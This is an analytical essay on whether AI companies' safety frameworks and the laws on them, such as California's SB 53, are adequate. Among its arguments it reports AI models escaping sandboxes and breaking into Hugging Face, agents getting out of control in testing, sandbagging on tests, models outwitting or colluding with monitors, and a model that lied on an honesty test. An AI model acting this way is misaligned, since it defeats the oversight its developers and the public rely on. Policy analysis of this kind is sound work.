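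Marginal risk is a much better argument against one company stopping alone than against regulation. A government that can bind all five companies doesn't have to take their behaviour as given, so it can compare a world with all five models to a world with none. Other dangerous models limit what a government can achieve only if they are beyond its control, because they come from another country or because people have already downloaded the weights.

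Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months, and that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. If they are right, a national ban on releasing dangerous models would mostly delay their spread. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair weak points, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could help defenders in this way.

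### Gradual progress

Google DeepMind gives the most careful version of the second premise in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025). The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that there will be no large, sudden jumps in general ability relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into AI. Under this assumption, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and see which fail as abilities improve, so they don't have to design protections today that would hold against an arbitrarily powerful system.

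The assumption justifies less waiting than it may seem to, because it doesn't limit how quickly progress happens in calendar time. Shah and colleagues also assume that progress may accelerate. If a tenfold increase in computing power and research effort takes a year now, AI researchers might one day shorten this to a month. Ability might still rise smoothly with each increase, and engineers could test the model at every stage, but a legislature would have a month's notice instead of a year's.

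The paper itself says that foresight is still needed even if progress is continuous, and that safety margins should be wider when improvement is less predictable. Google DeepMind's alert levels are one such margin.

Steady improvement can also produce a fairly sudden change in danger. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model gets one try at each, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack about 60% of the time. Testers who measured only completed attacks would see a sudden jump. A defender can fairly reply that testers who measured the separate steps would have expected it, though they would have to know which steps to measure.

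Much of the current argument over the second premise concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguishes two versions. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to produce iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball thinks weak recursion is common in history and strong recursion has never happened.

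Ball was responding to a METR study, which found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ball considers this good evidence of weak recursion, but suspects that people were still specifying most of the tasks. Critics complained that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, which makes the result hard for outsiders to judge.

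Several writers doubt that such a loop will run away. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's arguments that AI still automates only short stretches of research and that each further gain requires more resources. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose economic model suggests that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but does not expect a sudden takeoff.

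On the other side, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. Models were unreliable at sums in 2023 and solved a famous open problem in 2026, and Patel expects a similar change in AI's ability to improve itself. Scott Alexander complains in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker, a psychologist, has found further progress implausible at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019. Alexander's complaint is a reason not to rely on a general feeling that progress must soon slow, though it doesn't refute anyone's current argument.

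The sceptics make a reasonable case that a runaway loop is not imminent. That is not enough to support the second premise, because companies and governments could run short of time even if AI progressed much more slowly than in a runaway loop. Ball himself writes that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year or so than anyone has yet seen, and that it could make the best systems significantly riskier. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, but he wants the largest companies to let in outside evaluators, report incidents and undergo audits.

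### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the third premise furthest, starting with the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. They argue that new abilities affect the economy slowly because companies first have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says he expects this to take decades.

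Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 essay that an attacker need not go through the slow process of changing an organisation, so they do not treat slow adoption as a reason to relax about misuse. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, which means strengthening society's defences no matter who has the model. For example, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals find them.

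They prefer resilience because of the drawbacks they see in restriction. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted rather than actual harms, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. On this scale, they rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. They consider licences for new models and limits on models that anyone can download far more severe.

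Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare stopping the spread of dangerous AI models to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and its basic techniques are widely known. They expect that a government trying to keep dangerous models from spreading would need ever stricter controls, and would then have to start again with the next powerful digital technology.

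According to El Destape's *Está delirando* (2026), LeCun also worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping the rules to protect themselves from newcomers. But delaying regulation would not necessarily prevent this. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the leading companies already welcome regulation only when they have designed it, and they may well have more influence in a few years than they have now.

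A larger problem for the third premise is that safeguards take time to prepare. According to Karnofsky, security against state-backed attackers would probably take Anthropic more than two years. If the work takes that long, starting now should be compared with starting late, which could make a pause more likely. Preparing a measure is also much less burdensome than imposing it. A government can train inspectors and draft a licensing law without yet refusing anyone a licence.

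Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that such preparations tend to grow. They ask supporters of strict controls to say where they would stop, and predict that those who cannot will keep demanding more. The request is fair, and a supporter could meet it by proposing a law that expires unless legislators renew it, or one that applies only to models shown by testing to have certain abilities. The second option brings back the problem of choosing thresholds years in advance.

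Narayanan's position has become more specific. In May 2025, he and Kapoor published an essay subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", as listed in their index, *At a glance*. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but said he was not losing sleep over the possibility.

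That September, Narayanan went further in a comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research. He still expected people to remain necessary even if AI could perform every task that anyone can specify, because they would handle the hard-to-define work between tasks. He welcomed this bottleneck because it gives people chances to oversee the process. He wrote that a closed loop with no human in it could destroy that control, and that regulators would do better to target such a loop than the amount of computing power used or a threshold of harm.

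Narayanan thus concedes that at least one precautionary restriction is acceptable in principle, although his general outlook is the same. A rule against closed loops would restrict companies before any harm had occurred, which is the first of the three features that he and Kapoor warn about. It would avoid the second, because the company running the loop would itself be creating the danger.

### Acting in time

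The history of regulation gives reason to doubt the fourth premise. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, governments almost always regulate a technology well after its costs have become obvious. Gold miners in California blasted hillsides apart with high-pressure water, and they had devastated the Sacramento Valley by the time a court effectively ended the practice in 1884. The US stock market crashed in 1929, five years before the Securities and Exchange Commission was created. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the federal government did not begin to oversee its cause until 1969.

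In each of these cases, the harm itself was the warning. A society can survive a stock market crash and then write better rules, but the argument for waiting on AI depends on governments acting on signs of danger before a catastrophe. Critics say governments are ignoring such signs now. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asking how many more warnings from the companies' own engineers Congress needs, and reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Marcus notes that, more than three years after his testimony, nothing substantial had come to a vote.

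Defenders can point out that companies and the executive branch can act without Congress. According to the Hindustan Times column, the leading companies had been holding back some research models as too dangerous since April 2026. The US executive branch had been reviewing proposed releases since June and had intervened heavily in at least two cases, both involving Anthropic's models. This response was much quicker than the one to black lung, and it is the best evidence that a warning can lead to action.

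This evidence is awkward for anyone who also relies on the third premise. Officials can move this fast because they don't have to wait for legislation, and Narayanan and Kapoor count bypassing normal procedures among the things that make an intervention "extraordinary". A president who can impose a measure in weeks can also drop it in weeks, or use it against a company he dislikes. A law passed in advance would take longer but would give companies and the public clearer protection against abuse.

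Resilience has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in it, but governments have not, which they blame on "sclerosis in the federal government." They warn that continued failure to invest will force policymakers into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

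## The case that the plans are already inadequate

The strongest critics of the current plans accept the defenders' premise that little is known about future models. But they argue that if a field is too young to estimate its own risks, its developers have a reason to stop or slow down, and no excuse for going ahead with a thin plan.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer (April 2025), makes a detailed version of this argument. It appeared in a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, though the series presents its authors' own views. The paper points out that before engineers could calculate loads accurately, they built more cautiously, giving pressure vessels thicker walls and bridges extra supports. Some of these designs still failed,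 because metal turned brittle or wind made a bridge flutter in a way nobody had foreseen.

AI developers have no obvious way to build in extra protection, as an engineer can by making a wall thicker, because nobody knows which protections would hold against a much more capable model. Their main remaining safety margin is to develop models more slowly.

A company that is uncertain about a project's risk can also truthfully say that the risk may be tiny, but that doesn't make the project safe. Suppose the company thinks the project is equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe. The overall chance is then about 5%, because the worse possibility accounts for almost all of the average.

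By itself, this argument would rule out almost any new technology, since the first users of any technology know little about its dangers. It also needs the premise that the worst outcome is extremely bad and irreversible. Collman and colleagues contrast AI with a construction project, which may end in a deadly collapse but will not kill a billion people. They say nobody knows the limits of the harm frontier AI could do, and leading developers themselves talk about human extinction. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with today's knowledge. A reader who finds extinction far-fetched will see much less reason to stop, but most of their complaints about the plans would apply equally if the danger were an engineered pandemic.

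### Five documents and three tests

Collman and colleagues say a safety framework should manage the threats people already understand, improve understanding of the others, and protect against threats nobody yet understands. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where a careful person avoids the mines she can detect, gets better at detecting them, and tries not to step on the ones her detector misses.

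They found that most frameworks did best on known threats. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did somewhat better than the others at improving understanding, because they publish research on detecting misbehaviour in models. The frameworks largely lacked protection against threats not yet understood.

Newer versions have since replaced all five of the documents they reviewed. OpenAI's went out of date later the same month.

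| Company | Document reviewed | One of the objections | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, March 2025 | Left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was poorly understood | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Allowed further development of a model still rated "high" risk after safeguards | Version 2, April 2025 |
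| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Said only that it "may" put a model on hold | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Considered only catastrophes with a path that Meta could identify and simulate | Fuller version by July 2026 |
| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework, February 2025 | Relied heavily on benchmark scores, which guarantee little | Fuller version by July 2026 |

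The information on Meta and xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Some of the objections in the table may therefore be out of date, but a new version of a plan might not satisfy its critics. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 framework "clearly better" than the one it replaced but "totally inadequate", especially on misaligned AI. It complained that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

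The objection about persuasion shows what the critics mean by protection against unknown threats, which may sound like an impossible demand. Anthropic acknowledged the danger but left it out of its plan until it knew more. Collman and colleagues would have accepted a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage, but they did not accept poor understanding as a reason to omit it, because a poorly understood danger may be large.

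They found a related gap in Anthropic's promise to make a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Even if each of these threats posed little risk, their combined risk could be large. With 100 independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

Google DeepMind defined its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities each path required. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a minimum always exists. A model might help create a pathogen because it has a practical grasp of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A test for one of these abilities could miss the others. And since a model's abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses a threshold on the company's list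 may also have crossed one that the company didn't anticipate.

### What a passed test shows

A model that fails a test may do better when other people use it, so a test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Collman and colleagues accuse several companies of treating these results as upper bounds.

They illustrate the charge by adding the words they think are missing from the companies' sentences. They insert "assessed as" into Google DeepMind's description of safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, and "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ordinary safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. The additions matter because, under an if-then commitment, the company strengthens its safeguards only when it concludes that a model has reached a threshold.

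Suppose that before testing its new model, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can guide a novice to a biological weapon. Its tests would catch this ability four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 5%. The pass is useful evidence, but a company that treats it as proof of safety ignores the remaining 5% chance.

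Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could investigate an alarming test result further and overrule it, but had no comparable way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. OpenAI also promised new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues replied that nobody knew whether a 1.5-fold increase might be enough to produce a dangerous ability.

The problem gets worse if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests would then be least reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. Google DeepMind's main answer to deceptive models was automated monitoring of their written reasoning. Collman and colleagues object that a model could outwit a weaker AI monitor, and might collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself.

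The charge fits Anthropic less well than the others. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. It understood that passing a test leaves some doubt. This approach worked because Anthropic had identified the danger in advance and had the safeguards ready.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks has a procedure for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, before or after safeguards. They want companies to publish and explain figures for the estimated total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests, and the maximum residual risk they would accept.

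Critics contrast the frameworks with the practices of older industries. Nuclear plant operators need a deep understanding of how the plant works and enough backup systems to recover even from several failures that have never happened before. NASA often publishes its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises designers of large aircraft to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure to around one in a billion per flight hour.

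The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a numerical risk tolerance in *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986). For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, the goal is at most 5 in 10 million. The goal guides regulators, and plants don't have to prove that they meet it exactly. But anyone can see how much risk the commission considers acceptable and argue that it should be lower.

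To match this, an AI company would have to choose a harm and a limit. The nuclear figure would be very demanding. If each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe must stay at or below one in two million, so must the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone.

A company might choose a looser limit, such as one chance in 100,000 per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. It would then have to estimate whether it met that limit. If 50 people a year tried to use its model for such an attack, its safeguards stopped 98% of them, and each of the rest had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the yearly chance of an attack would be about one in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop 99.98% of the attempts.

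The company would need similar estimates for stolen models, cyberattacks, and models that act against their operators, including models used only by its own staff. It would also have to add an allowance for dangers it had not foreseen and say what it would do if the total exceeded the limit. Collman and colleagues accept that the allowance might be a guess but think it would still be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance.

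An obvious objection is that risk estimates made without data are misleading. Nuclear engineers can draw on failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has a record of how often AI systems escape human control. Even data that would be easier to collect is missing. According to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. A figure invented to fill such a gap could look scientific and give a company an excuse to release a dangerous model. Anthropic is similarly cautious about precision in its current policy, where it says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards the model will need.

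The space shuttle illustrates the danger. In an appendix to the official 1986 inquiry into the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' number was far worse than admitting ignorance would have been. But because they had stated it, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimates and show how unreasonable it was.

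Collman and colleagues give a similar answer. They expect people to attack the companies' risk estimates, and consider this the main reason to publish them. If a company knows little, its estimate should cover a wide range and change as it learns. A company that releases a model has already decided that the risk is acceptable, so leaving out the estimate only hides part of the reasoning. If publication is too difficult, they would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can halt the work.

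The critics have the better argument about disclosure, but publishing a probability would protect people only if someone other than the company could reject it. The critics don't give a probability either, even though they call an extinction-level disaster very likely. Still, it seems fair to expect more from a company asking for permission to build something than from its critics.

Anthropic can also cite its argument against stopping unilaterally, though it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Collman and colleagues would reply that if Anthropic believes its work reduces the overall danger, it should estimate how much risk its models add and how much its safety research removes. They knew of no such analysis when they wrote, before Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports.

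### Learning from accidents

Defenders can also call it unfair to compare a policy first written in 2023 with the standards of mature industries, which had decades to develop them. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical goals almost thirty years after the first large American nuclear power plant opened, and seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Collman and colleagues concede that good risk management usually takes decades of trial and error, that few people have the necessary skills, and that imposing it early slows innovation.

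They answer that trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. Manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died unnecessarily, but each crash did limited harm, so others could study it and build safer cars.

For some of the harms that safety frameworks cover, engineers may learn exactly what went wrong but too late to use the lesson. An engineered pathogen may keep spreading after its makers discover their mistake. A company cannot recall model weights once thieves have copied them, and an AI system that has escaped its operators might resist their attempts to correct it.

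Smaller accidents can provide some of the missing experience. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models. It decided to train them without live internet access and started using its strongest models to look for ways out of its systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which Constantin reported would add about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made these changes within months, much faster than carmakers adopted seat belts.

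This is the best evidence for the defenders' view that companies can improve as they go. But OpenAI could learn because the damage was limited and people found out about it. If it waits for a breakout before strengthening its defences, it is betting that the first serious one will be survivable. Small accidents are also less informative about large ones if the causes differ. For example, a company may learn little about how a better deceiver would fail by studying a model that is bad at hiding its behaviour.

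The plans are immature because the field is young, but that doesn't show that developing more capable models at the present speed is safe. This matters more the closer current models are to causing irreversible harm. If such harm is still far off, companies have time to learn from smaller failures, as carmakers did.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Every document that Collman and colleagues reviewed is out of date, but the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, apparently the latest, in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the area on safety frameworks, the institute drew on indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that also publishes its own scores.

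Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in that area, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. Anthropic's written framework earned a B-, so the reviewers thought considerably better of its plan than of its readiness for the most extreme risks.

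Several of their criticisms match those in the MIRI essay. They found that companies rarely gave numerical thresholds and almost never had genuinely independent reviews of their safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period, which was therefore largely unassessed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

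The scores themselves show less of a decline among the leaders. Anthropic scored 2.67 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), compared with 2.66 in July. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score dropped only from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, so such small differences mean little. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss.

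The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and says openly that the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Some of the reviewers are campaigners too. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the institute. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the strictest reviewers lowered the average.

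The index also rests on limited evidence. The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and the institute could not independently check the companies' claims. A secretive company with good practices could score worse than an open one with mediocre practices. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach or the changes OpenAI made afterwards. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to disclose than of how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe.

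The institute admits that its method may also undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. People who have worked inside the companies know more about that culture, and some of their assessments are harsher than the index. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major releases until he resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Robinson's criticism concerns more ordinary dangers, so it does not depend on the most disputed premise in the MIRI essay.

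## The case for accepting unfinished plans only with outside checks

Robinson could judge OpenAI's safety culture, and Karnofsky could describe the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because each had worked at the company he described. Most people have to take such accounts and the companies' reassurances on trust. Some researchers and legislators would therefore let companies design their own safety plans while so little is known, provided that outsiders can see the evidence and check that the companies keep their promises.

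In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this position into practice. The guide describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

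Regulating too early and regulating too late are both dangerous. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, it would have locked in testing rules that Anthropic dropped a year later. But if it had waited for the science to settle, it would still have had no rules in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

One proposed solution is "trust but verify," a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to choose how they manage risk, but they must disclose the evidence behind their methods, and government bodies must be able to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and colleagues regard California's current law as a first step of this kind and say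 more should follow.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives the companies' reports.

People can support this position without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Those who think the risk is small give up little by asking companies to show their evidence, which would give those who think it is large a way to prove it. But disclosing evidence doesn't reduce a risk unless somebody acts on the evidence, so the position would not satisfy Collman and colleagues if a company could publish alarming evidence and carry on.

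### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, up to $1 million per violation, if the company breaks its own framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

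SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover but prescribes very little of what the company has to say about them.

| Topic | What SB 53 requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Describe its thresholds and how it assesses models against them | Which abilities count, where each threshold lies, which tests to use |
| Safeguards | Describe how it responds to the results | Which safeguards to apply and how well they must work |
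| Release | Describe how it reviews the risks first, and publish a summary by the release date | How much risk is acceptable |
| Outside testers | Describe how it uses them, and report how far they were involved with each model | Whom to invite, if anyone, and what access to give |
| Changes to the framework | Publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether the new version is weaker |
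| Models used internally | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk | How to assess that risk |

California's SB 53 does not require a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model, and it sets no maximum level of risk. It does protect employees who report dangers, and outsiders may have no other way to learn about problems the company has left out of its reports.

California's SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, left the audits out of SB 53, though he predicted in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Legislators weakened SB 53 further before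 passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

On marginal risk, however, SB 53 is often stricter than the companies' own reasoning. It excludes dangers from information that people can already find in much the same form outside foundation models, the broad type of AI system that includes ChatGPT and Claude. A company therefore can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot would give the same instructions.

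The rules on reporting incidents are a weak point in a law meant to produce evidence. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

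The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the fourth category. Lawyers could dispute nearly every word of that category's definition. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower reporting threshold so that companies have to report such break-ins. The state's first anonymised summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027, so it is too early to say how much evidence the law will produce.

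New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which California's law does not.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act (2024) imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following a code of practice is a recognised way to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations of models, and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

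The American state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### The record of compliance

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. It looks for violations, so its findings can't show how often companies comply, but it has documented several cases in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

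The best-known case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated "High" for cyberattack risk. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against such models deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks.

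OpenAI denied this. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said the extra safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

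The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

OpenAI interpreted its own rule in its own favour when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though this doesn't show that the model was dangerous. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse breaking a framework on those grounds, so a court could have settled what the rule meant. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

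Google faced a milder charge. It promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, reports that an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have done the tests, but outsiders could not see them when the public started using the model.

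xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the weakest record of the four. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's tests and risks. It published one the following month. No American law required a card at the time. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so the same delay today would expose xAI to a fine.

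That August, xAI also published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The commitment was one of the clearest any company had made, but its precise wording did not ensure that xAI would keep it. The number did make the breach easy to see, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a sentence meant.

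Companies have also kept promises that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic did so when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" and later Astra "Critical", even though lower ratings would have spared it stricter duties and unwelcome publicity. These cases show that a company can follow a voluntary plan against its short-term interest, but not whether it would still do so if that meant a year's delay.

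### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, bringing two claims under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

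The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, it is the kind of information "trust but verify" is supposed to reveal, and it reached the public through the state's lawsuit.

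Subpoenas did not get the state everything it wanted from OpenAI. The state says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages describing selected incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson calls the company's response to the breach extensive and transparent, and says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

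The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would together pay $400,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. A court might count differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fine. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an earlier letter in which attorneys general from several states made a similar request, calling on OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe. Unlike that letter, an injunction would be legally binding.

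### The voluntary checks of 2026

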